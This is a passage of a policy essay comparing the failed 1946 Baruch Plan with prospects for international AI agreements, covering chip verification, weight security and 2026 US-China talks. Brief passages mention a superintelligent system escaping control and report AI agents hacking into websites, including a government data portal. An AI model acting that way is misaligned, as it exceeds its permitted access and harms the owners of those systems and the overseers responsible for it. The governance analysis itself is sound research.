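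For Roosevelt to have survived, only his health would have had to be different. McGeorge Bundy, a national security adviser in the 1960s who later wrote a history of the bomb, believed Roosevelt would have made international control "his own most pressing business". Chace agrees and points to Roosevelt's wartime idea of "Four Policemen", in which the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China would keep the peace together. He thinks this idea might have led Roosevelt to accept Stimson's plan or to negotiate a fixed number of bombs for each great power.

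The second of these possibilities deserves more attention than it usually gets. Stalin would not have had to give up his programme, and a small hidden stock would have mattered less than under a total ban. But an American president would have had to tell voters that he had agreed to a Soviet atomic arsenal, and Chace admits that it would have been very hard to persuade them to accept this.

Roosevelt's secrecy towards Stalin in 1944 also counts against Bundy's view. Craig and Radchenko, as quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, believe that Truman began his presidency more inclined to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his. They also think Roosevelt meant to use the bomb as diplomatic leverage. Had he lived, Roosevelt would have had more authority with Congress than Truman and more experience of Stalin, but he would have faced the same Soviet programme, the same spy scandal and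 the same problem of inspection.

Wallace would have become president in April 1945 if the Democrats had renominated him for vice-president in July 1944. The film director Oliver Stone has claimed that there would then have been no Cold War. Wallace was probably more willing to take the first step than any other American leader who could realistically have come to power. When he ran for president in 1948, he wanted to put American bombs in escrow with the United Nations. As president, he might have stopped production in 1945 and given Stalin the assurance that Truman never offered.

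Steil finds no sign that this would have satisfied Moscow. In the spring of 1948 Wallace secretly met Gromyko to ask for Stalin's endorsement of his peace proposals. Gromyko reported to Moscow that Wallace's ideas on disarmament were much like the official American and British position, because Wallace also thought trust had to come first. Steil concludes that a Wallace presidency would only have delayed the Cold War until the election of November 1948, which Wallace would almost certainly have lost. Wallace later doubted that he could have won over Congress or the public.

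The cable is weaker evidence than Steil suggests, since in 1948 Wallace was a minor candidate with nothing to offer. Stalin might have responded differently to a president who had actually impounded American bombs. But the doubts about Congress hold in either case, and a unilateral halt would not have revealed what Soviet factories were doing.

Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors "might have chosen a more accommodating course". This too would have been a small change to history, since Stalin was 66 and reportedly ill that October. His actual death, in March 1953, provides the nearest thing to a test. His successors agreed to end the war in Korea within a few months and withdrew from Austria in 1955. But they also tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953 and rejected Eisenhower's proposal for aerial inspection in 1955.

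When Stalin died in 1953, his successors had an arsenal to protect. If he had died in 1945, they would have had only a crash programme a few weeks old, which might have been easier to bargain over, although Beria ran it and would have been a leading candidate for power. Stalin's death would have removed the largest obstacle on the Soviet side, but it would not have persuaded the Joint Chiefs to give up the American stockpile, and some officials in Washington might have preferred to wait and see what else the new leaders would concede.

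The United States and the Soviet Union could have had equal armies and equal atomic forces in 1946 only if the war had gone differently. Either the Soviet Union would have needed a bomb project as large and as early as the American one, or neither country could have had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest only that parity would have made it easier to identify an even bargain. It would have eased the dispute about who should disarm first, and Americans would not have needed the bomb to offset the Soviet army. But if each country had had a dozen bombs, each would still have feared that the other was hiding more, and both would have had a stockpile to give up. When the two governments later reached rough parity, they limited their arsenals but did not give them up.

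### How separate were the obstacles?

Each of these changes still leaves an obstacle to agreement, which seems to support the verdict that the failure was overdetermined. The strength of that support depends on whether the obstacles were separate, as an example with invented numbers can show.

Suppose an agreement needed four things: Stalin's consent to foreign inspectors, American willingness to give up the bombs, an order of steps that both sides could accept, and enough goodwill to keep the deal alive until the last step. Give each a 20 per cent chance, and suppose that none of them affects the others. The chance of getting all four is

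0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16 per cent.

If a better negotiator raises the chance of agreeing on the steps from 20 to 60 per cent, the overall chance of success also triples, but only from 0.16 to 0.48 per cent, so failure is still almost certain.

Now suppose that all four depend on whether the two governments are hostile to each other. There is an 80 per cent chance that they are, and in that case each condition has only a 5 per cent chance of being met. If they are not hostile, each has an 80 per cent chance. Averaged over both cases, every condition still has a 20 per cent chance, so a historian who examined them one at a time would notice no difference from the first example. But the conditions now tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of an agreement is

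(0.2 × 0.8⁴) + (0.8 × 0.05⁴) ≈ 0.082, or about 8 per cent.

Without the hostility, the chance rises to 41 per cent. Four obstacles can therefore mean that the case was nearly hopeless or that a single change could have transformed it.

Zaidi and Dafoe's description is closer to the second example. They call the obstacles interrelated and say that the strategic ones tended to cause the confusion in policymaking and the lack of support. If so, the failure had fewer independent causes than their list suggests. It might have been just as hard to prevent, but a failure with one underlying cause is not overdetermined in the strict sense. They also warn that the episode is a single case in which one large shock to the decision-makers could have changed the outcome, a caution that is difficult to reconcile with their verdict.

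Hostility connected many of the obstacles, including the American generals' attachment to the bomb and Soviet fears of inspection, but friendly countries wanted bombs too. Britain, Washington's closest ally, still built its own and tested it in October 1952. France followed in 1960. Craig and Radchenko's thesis fits these cases well, because a government that does not fear its ally may still not want to depend on it. For this reason, the 41 per cent in the example is probably too high.

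The claim that the plan's failure was overdetermined is most convincing for the changes that Washington could have made by itself in 1946. A different negotiator or milder terms would have left Stalin's programme running and the problem of inspection unsolved. The claim is weaker when applied to Stalin himself. Zaidi and Dafoe list his death among their most distant counterfactuals, alongside radically more far-sighted leaders and a successful American attack on the Soviet programme, but he was 66 and ailing, so his death was not a distant possibility. If it would have been enough to produce an agreement, the failure depended on his survival, however many other obstacles there seemed to be. Zubok says only that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating, and nobody has shown that they would have let in inspectors or that the United States would have given up its bombs in return.

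## How far does the comparison with artificial intelligence hold?

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan because they expected governments to face a similar problem with artificial intelligence. Much of the concern is about superintelligence, a future system that would far outperform humans at almost every mental task. Whoever built one first might gain power over everyone else, or might lose control of it. Governments that took either danger seriously might want to limit one another's work. The years after Hiroshima are one of the few times great powers discussed limiting each other's work on a new technology.

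### What writers on AI take from nuclear history

To find out how researchers use the comparison, Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, and followed up their reference lists. She kept 43 works that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely enough, and works that made no recommendations. She sorted the rest by the problem they addressed:

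- how societies first try to control a transformative technology;
- risks to international security, and strategies for dealing with them;
- international institutions and agreements;
- safety regulation within a single country.

The Baruch Plan belongs mainly to the first group, in which Hatz lists only five works. Recent writers more often draw on later arrangements, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

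Critics often object that AI and nuclear technology are too different for one to guide policy on the other. Hatz replies that most uses of the analogy don't need close similarity. Some writers adapt a nuclear concept. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, turned mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter a rival's bid for superintelligence by threatening to attack the infrastructure it depends on. Others look to nuclear history for mistakes to avoid, or cite its bolder proposals to show that equally bold ones for AI deserve discussion.

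Hatz is persuasive about concepts and bold proposals, but a warning requires more similarity than she suggests, because the Baruch Plan's failure is a warning about AI only if whatever defeated the plan in 1946 is also present today. Her selection rules may also have favoured the analogy, since people who think the analogy is useless have little reason to study a nuclear case in depth.

### Competing lessons from the Baruch Plan

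Zaidi and Dafoe think that failure was overdetermined, but they find some encouragement in how far the idea got. Their first lesson is that proposals that would normally look naive or extreme can become official policy in the right circumstances. They add that supporters will have different motives, and that such a proposal may need the backing of realists, who think mainly about national power and whose support can be cynical and short-lived.

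The Baruch Plan offers a limited lesson for artificial intelligence, because it is much easier for a government to announce a plan than to carry it out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites a precedent for each of its articles but notes that precedent shows a measure can be put into practice, not that it will work. The Baruch Plan shows even less, since no government put it into practice.

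In a RAND report that Hatz summarises, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They infer that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it preserves one country's lead. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They see no similar shared understanding of what would make AI stable.

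The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, attacked the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. But Stalin had ordered a bomb ten months before Baruch presented the plan and might have refused a fairer one too, so unfairness may not be the whole reason it failed. An AI agreement that froze one country's lead would probably fail, but fairness alone would not be enough to make one succeed.

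Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that governments should again consider the central idea of the 1946 proposals, an international monopoly, with a single organisation controlling the most advanced AI. They think this would require less invasive monitoring than checking many national projects, though it might erode national sovereignty. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants reasoned similarly when they argued that a uranium mine outside the Authority's control would itself be a warning.

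Emery-Xu and colleagues also found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They compare the monopoly with verified limits on national projects and with a regime they call NPT+, which would combine non-proliferation with rules on use. They conclude that it is too soon to choose among the three. The experience of 1946 suggests that a monopoly would face at least as much resistance as inspection, because the Soviet government eventually offered to admit inspectors but never accepted international ownership.

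Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, sees "no appetite" among governments for anything as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency, although he argued for an international AI agency himself in 2021. He points out that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, does not mention such an agency and asks only for a proposal for an office to coordinate the UN's existing work. International organisations also often oppose the direct participation of private companies, which do most of the work on AI.

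Chesterman was describing the politics of early 2025, and governments' interest in international control can change quickly. In September 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt rejected international control at Hyde Park, and sixteen months later 47 states voted to create the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC). But the bombing of Hiroshima came between those dates, and a comparable shock may not happen with AI.

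Campaigners use the Baruch Plan both as a model and as a warning. *Cold War to Code War* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, presents the plan as the alternative to decades of nuclear deterrence and near-accidents. The group concludes from the plan's failure that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would serve humanity. It wants AI agreements to begin with measures that build trust, such as shared technical standards and outside audits. Its model for these is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which produced the missile limits of 1972. It also suggests an international organisation that would fund safe uses of AI, so that every member would have a stake in it.

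The 1972 US-Soviet arms limits are not a close model for controlling AI. The two sides checked compliance by satellite, while an audit of an AI company is closer to the on-site inspections that the negotiators avoided. ControlAI also describes the loss of sovereignty in arms control as "largely symbolic", but the Baruch Plan would have required Stalin to hand over mines and plants and let foreigners survey his country.

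Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that an agency with partial, targeted powers may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency's later success in winning members supports this. The post's claim that a few small changes to history could have avoided much of the nuclear danger is hard to reconcile with the Soviet evidence.

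Some researchers would drop the nuclear model altogether. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. They prefer bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for widely available technologies. Such bodies work best when every member gains from common rules. They would be a poor guide to stopping a government from building something it expected to decide a war.

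Writers disagree partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that a governance structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that could cause broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that officials can monitor. Vermeer thinks the looser governance of the internet may be a better model for AI that poses little risk. The comparison with 1946 is therefore most useful for the largest and most expensive systems.

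### 1946 and 2026 compared

| | 1946 | 2026 | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies | Harder in most respects |
| Leaders | One country has the bomb | Several companies compete, mainly in the United States and China | Mixed |
| Evidence of danger | Two destroyed cities | Forecasts that experts dispute, and harm on a far smaller scale | Harder |
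| Civilian use | Mostly a hope for the future | Already widespread | Harder |
| Strategic value | Very large from the first few bombs, levelling off later | Rises with performance, with no obvious limit | Depends on whether one advance could be decisive |

In 1946 the American government owned the bomb plants and paid companies to run them. By contrast, Chesterman notes that companies released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked in 2022. Governments would need national laws to make companies obey a treaty, and the companies would have money and influence to resist. But a government can restrict a company without giving up a weapon of its own, whereas Truman's generals were defending their own arsenal when they advised him to keep the bombs.

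This advantage would shrink if governments took over the most advanced work. An American commission has recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI with human-level abilities. In January 2025, *The Manhattan Trap* observed that the proposal had so far had little influence on American policy. It also predicted that the cost of the first superintelligence project would limit potential developers to well-resourced states that control AI companies, data centres and chip factories. If so, an effective agreement might need only a few governments at first.

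Because AI has several competitors, no country would have to begin by surrendering a monopoly. The United States and China could stop comparable work on the same day, which would avoid much of the quarrel over stages that divided Baruch and Gromyko. But a close race gives each side more reason to fear that even a short pause would lose it the lead. Hatz reports that Stafford and colleagues modelled such races and found them particularly dangerous when competitors were closely matched.

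The gap between the competitors is also wider in chips than in AI systems. According to Horowitz and Kahn, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. They add that the American company Nvidia dominates design. If an agreement limited each country to the chips it already had, China might well see it as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

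The danger was much easier to see in 1946. Delegates to the UNAEC disagreed about how to control atomic bombs, but nobody had to persuade them that a bomb could destroy a city. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the accident risks of AI as subtler and more dependent on theory, and warn that future technologies may not cause visible harm before governments have to decide how to control them. Even so, more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, recognised risks from the misuse or unintended behaviour of advanced AI at a British summit in 2023, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

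The risk of losing control of an AI system could make agreement easier. A bomb mainly threatened the country it was aimed at, so Stalin had no reason to fear the success of his own programme. A superintelligent system that escaped control could harm the country that built it. A government that believed this would gain less from cheating and would have a reason to hold back even if it thought its rival might cheat. But this would help only if both governments believed it, and the evidence for loss of control is much less direct than the evidence from Hiroshima of the bomb's destructive power.

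Civilian use is a larger obstacle to controlling AI than it was to controlling atomic energy in 1946. The world then had no atomic power industry, so strict control would mainly have deprived countries of a future benefit. Ordinary people already use AI, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, and limits on it could immediately hurt businesses that have nothing to do with weapons. AI as a whole is also widespread, and its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe linked both features to failed arms control. Few organisations can afford the largest training projects, so those projects mainly have the second feature.

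The first bomb transformed a country's strategic position, but Zaidi and Dafoe argue that extra bombs added little once the country could reliably retaliate after being attacked. They see no obvious point at which further advances in AI would similarly stop adding much. Without one, neither side could safely stop, whereas the superpowers could when they froze the number of their missile launchers in 1972.

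Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no equivalent of the first bomb, because its value rises gradually with performance. This would make an agreement easier to monitor, since a small violation would bring only a small advantage. They accept that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting lead, but they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven. If a single advance could be decisive, inspectors would have to be almost certain of catching a violation, as they would have had to be in a world without atomic bombs.

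Relations between the leading powers might also be more favourable than in the 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that today's great powers know more about one another and have less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did. The point about information still seems sound, but the one about interests has looked weaker since the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in 2022.

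### Chips as a counterpart to uranium

Developers train a large AI model by using data to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. This takes an enormous number of calculations, usually run on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. The three main inputs are data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, but compute depends on physical chips that officials could count, so many proposals treat advanced chips as a counterpart to fissile material.

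An agreement could set a threshold of compute above which a forbidden system would become possible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that the limit could apply to a project's total calculations or to the number a group of chips can perform per second. Officials would then have to verify all compute above the threshold. The paper covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether people could break the rules with ordinary computers or consumer graphics chips. It assesses technical feasibility and does not consider legal, commercial or sovereignty objections.

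Advanced chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium. The Atomic Development Authority would have had to search the whole Soviet Union for ore, but only a few factories make advanced chips, and officials could start counting them there. A hidden stock of chips would also lose much of its value as better ones appeared, whereas plutonium remains usable in bombs for a very long time.

Inspectors could visit declared chips to confirm where they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists on-site inspection as an established but invasive method, and video inspection as a somewhat less mature alternative. A newer method, which the paper rates as not invasive, measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server whose location is known. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the answer arrives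 within four thousandths of a second, the signal has travelled at most about 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within about 600 kilometres of the server. A slow answer does not show that the chip is farther away, because a busy network can also cause delay.

The paper suggests that governments could test these methods on chip exports before relying on them in a wider agreement. This would give engineers useful experience. But China might distrust a system that the United States first used to enforce its own export controls, much as Soviet officials distrusted an Authority that would have depended on American experts.

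Inspectors who know where chips are still need to find out what the chips are computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster, a group of connected chips. A fingerprint here is a short code calculated from data, which changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors could use the records as raw evidence to check the operator's claims about what it ran. The method does not require both sides to trust the same processor, which matters because each might suspect the other of tampering with it. It does not cover finding undeclared clusters.

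Governments might also want to restrict research that would allow developers to train dangerous systems with less compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could review logs of training data for signs of forbidden methods. According to the paper, inspectors would probably know about large clusters but might miss small, secret data centres. A violator could develop better algorithms and train models with them at a secret site, but checks on the monitored clusters would still stop the violator from using them on the largest sources of compute.

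*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls hardware controls "technically feasible in principle but unevenly mature in practice". Hatz reports a fairly hopeful view from Baker, who studied nuclear verification. Baker argued in 2023 that the difficulties with AI could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled successfully, provided that governments focus on things they can check, such as chips, and prepare the methods and institutions in advance.

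### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

Physics sets a lower limit on the fissile material a bomb needs, but better methods can keep reducing the compute that a given AI system needs. Suppose a forbidden system now needs 100,000 chips and researchers cut that number by two-thirds every year (both figures are invented). After three years, about 3,700 chips would be enough. Officials would have to keep lowering the threshold for inspection, which would cover more ordinary businesses, and secret sites would be easier to hide because they would need fewer chips.

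Finished systems are also much easier to spread than finished bombs. Someone who steals or publishes a model's weights can make any number of copies, and each copy can run on far fewer chips than training required. Hatz, Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on compute, concede that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. They add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. An agreement on training would therefore need strict security for weights as well, since inspectors could not reverse a leak by counting chips.

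The world also has a large stock of chips that no international body has counted. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite American controls, and expect Chinese companies to learn to make comparable chips eventually. When Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet Union did not have even a working experimental reactor, so the Authority would at first have had few undeclared plants to find. An AI agreement made now would have to begin with a search for chips already in use, and each government would have to decide how many unaccounted-for chips it could tolerate.

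Inspection could also expose secrets, as it would have in 1946. The United States rejected a proposal to verify the ban on biological weapons over concerns about proprietary information, according to Wasil and colleagues, and AI companies' algorithms and weights are commercially valuable too. The problem is worse for military systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that counting explosives does not make them less useful, but cyber weapons get almost all their value from secrecy. They also say that great powers have never accepted monitoring as invasive as the International Atomic Energy Agency's. Their claim may understate what is possible, because the 1991 START treaty let American and Soviet inspectors stay at certain missile plants around the clock and search any vehicle large enough to carry a missile.

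Digital methods might reduce this conflict between inspection and secrecy in a way that was impossible in 1946. The Authority's geologists would inevitably have seen railways and airfields, but a device that recorded only fingerprints of a cluster's data might let inspectors check whether its owner had obeyed a limit without seeing the model. If both sides trusted the device, a government could accept close monitoring at much less risk to its security. Engineers would first have to show that such devices work on large clusters and resist tampering by a state, and inspectors would still need another way to find undeclared clusters.

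## How can one tell whether a chance for an AI agreement has been missed?

The dispute about 1946 suggests five questions for testing a claim that governments have missed a chance to control artificial intelligence:

- Did someone with authority offer definite terms, or could that person realistically have offered them?
- Would the other side have accepted those terms?
- Could each side have checked the other's compliance at a cost both could tolerate?
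- Would the agreement have lasted?
- Did later events make a similar agreement impossible?

A single set of terms has to pass all five tests, so it isn't enough for different proposals to pass different ones. Stimson's terms of September 1945 were mild enough that Stalin might have signed them, but they included no inspectors. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have given a clear warning of cheating, but it depended on international ownership, which the Soviet government never accepted. Nobody has yet described terms that Stalin would probably have accepted and that would also have held up against his bomb programme.

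### Why an official proposal proves so little

An official proposal is not enough to show that a chance for agreement existed. Baruch and Gromyko made official proposals five days apart in June 1946, and by that standard both would count as missed chances, even though the two agreements could not both have taken effect.

A public proposal is good evidence of what a government was willing to say. Officials risk little by making an offer they expect the other side to refuse, and it may bring them credit abroad, as Groves hoped Baruch's plan would. The proposal doesn't show how the other side would have answered in private, what inspectors could have found, or whether a later government would have kept the bargain. Its terms may also be less definite than they look. Baruch offered to dispose of the American bombs, but his own advisers had not agreed on who would decide when to do so.

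A chance for an agreement may have existed even if nobody proposed one. In September 1945, for example, Truman had Stimson's terms and could have sent them to Moscow. But it is harder to support the claim that a chance was missed when no offer was made, because the other government never had to decide how to answer.

Public acceptance can also mislead. Stalin's government readily agreed to the UNAEC in December 1945, when agreeing did not require it to give anything up. Public refusals are hard to interpret too, because a government may be bargaining. Gromyko's first draft did not provide for inspectors, but a year later his government offered some.

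### The calls from AI companies

In 2026 some heads of AI companies called for slower AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Indian news agency ANI (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, the essay set out three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, posted that Amodei was right.

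Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic. He implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

Amodei and Altman had more direct power over the technology than Niels Bohr had in 1944, when he could only advise the leaders who controlled the bomb project. As chief executives, they could admit evaluators or stop a training run, so they had the authority to make their promises about evaluators. But they could not offer China an agreement between governments or speak for Chinese developers. Agreeing that companies should pace themselves also does not settle how fast they may go, who measures it, or what happens to a company that goes faster. "Pacing the Frontier", the letter of July 2026, had even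 less force, because it could call for restraint but could not commit a government to it.

The voluntary accord that Trump signed with six technology companies on 29 September produced more definite terms, but only inside the United States. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, lists the deadlines the companies later accepted. Each company was to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December 2026. By the end of January 2027, each was to have minimum standards for internal controls, and an independent board committee was to meet and review its compliance. The controls are partly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. China promised nothing in return, and an auditor that an American company chooses and pays is unlikely to reassure Beijing.

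### The US-China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments had the authority to make an agreement. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, then met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that their summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But on 25 September the White House announced that the dialogue would continue and that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting incidents.

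ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. Both describe an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while the Chinese State Council said it would take place in November. The White House also called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so readers could easily mistake this for an agreement about superintelligence in the usual sense.

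Neither statement mentions any limits. The public statements also do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wondered whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash.

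Some Chinese commentators wanted the channel to have firmer rules. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested that the two governments first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, with some consequence for failing to report. It also called for more countries to have a say. It cited a person close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been very short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November.

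The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the American side in the AI dialogue with China. In a November speech, he said he expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed the next session for 27 November. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as planned for November, and argued that the two sides should discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

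Public reports up to early December do not show whether the session took place or what it produced. If it did not take place, the governments missed a meeting, which is a much smaller loss than missing an agreement. They could hold it later, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

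So far this looks more like the Moscow conference of December 1945 than the Baruch Plan. Two governments have agreed to talk, without either conceding much, and have left the difficult questions to a later meeting. There is no sign yet that either has offered to limit the most advanced AI. Anyone claiming that they missed a chance for such limits in autumn 2026 would therefore have to show that one of them could have made that offer.

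The incident channel is a separate and much smaller agreement, and it has better prospects. It requires no inspectors, although a government could keep an incident secret. The writer Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, gave an example of how it might help. If AI agents broke into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. The danger is real, since OpenAI had already admitted that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

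But the channel might not survive if relations worsen. China's commerce ministry has made the dialogue part of the trade talks, and the trade truce between the two countries was due to end on 10 January 2027. 蕭 reported from Hong Kong, in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白*, that on 1 December the ministry accused the United States of trying to suppress Chinese AI with new rules on advanced chips and on renting computing power overseas.

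### The understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi also discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

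The Chinese account was vaguer. According to the news agency Xinhua, as relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It adds that Xi agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more decisions than the 2024 agreement, so it is more ambitious but harder to define. A commander might approve a whole operation in advance or confirm each strike, and both could count as human involvement.

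Neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. To check it properly, inspectors would probably need to see how an army's command systems pass on orders, which an army would be very reluctant to show a rival, so the transparency-security trade-off looks severe here. If the arrangement has any effect, it will probably be because each government wants its own commanders in control anyway and so has little to gain from cheating.

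### What nobody outside the two governments can know

Selected remarks from November 2026 could easily make an agreement look impossible. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. He later told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times). Bessent told CNBC that the United States must stay ahead.

Other remarks suggest the opposite. According to Frudd, Trump also announced "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI. All of these speakers had audiences besides the other government. Trump's included voters and investors,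 and Beijing's support for the UN appeals to the many countries left out of a two-party dialogue.

The Soviet case shows how little a leader's public statements can reveal about his private position. A newspaper reader in October 1946 knew that Stalin had called strict international control necessary. The telegrams that show how he and Molotov prepared their position became public only in 2020, and they still leave out much of what historians would like to know. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that they concentrate on the United States partly because historians have written so much less about the Soviet side. Any judgement made in 2026 about what Xi or Trump would privately accept rests on less evidence than the weakest verdict on Stalin, and should be provisional.

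Some actions will provide evidence sooner than the archives will. The two governments could name the officials at each end of the incident channel, agree on what they must report, and test the channel. The strongest sign would be one government warning the other about an incident embarrassing to itself before journalists found out. A government that only wanted to look cooperative would have little reason to do this. If the governments ever discuss limits on training, another sign would be either of them starting to list the data centres it would declare.

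### Two opposite mistakes

One mistake is to call every failed proposal a lost chance. People who do this usually compare what happened with what would have happened if the proposal had worked as its supporters intended. They assume that the other government would have signed and complied, and that political support would have lasted for years. They can also misjudge why the proposal failed, by blaming whoever made the last visible mistake, such as Baruch when he insisted that no country be able to veto punishment for violations, even though that person may not have been able to change the outcome.

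The opposite mistake is to conclude from the failure of 1946 that governments cannot agree to control a powerful technology. An example with invented numbers shows how little one failure can prove. Suppose an observer in 1945 thought there was a 50 per cent chance that agreements of this kind almost never succeed, with only a 5 per cent chance each time, and a 50 per cent chance that they succeed half the time. The observer would have put the chance of success at 27.5 per cent. After one failure, the probability that the pessimistic view is right becomes

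(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.66

The pessimistic view has become more likely, but the chance that the next attempt succeeds has fallen only to about 20.5 per cent. That figure also assumes that the next attempt is of the same kind. The more AI differs from atomic energy, the less the observer should change the estimate.

A single case can refute a claim about what always happens. In 1946 the danger was plain to everyone and the rivals had just fought on the same side, yet they did not agree, so fear alone is not enough to bring rivals together. The Baruch Plan also refutes the claim that a leading power will never offer to share control of its main advantage, although it does not show that such a power would keep its word.

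Zaidi and Dafoe recommend studying particular moments in the episode, rather than relying on its outcome, to see how officials formed beliefs, reacted to information and chose strategies. The August 1946 meeting of Baruch's advisers, for example, shows that a government can make a public offer before deciding what the offer means. The same could easily happen with AI, whatever the differences between chips and uranium.

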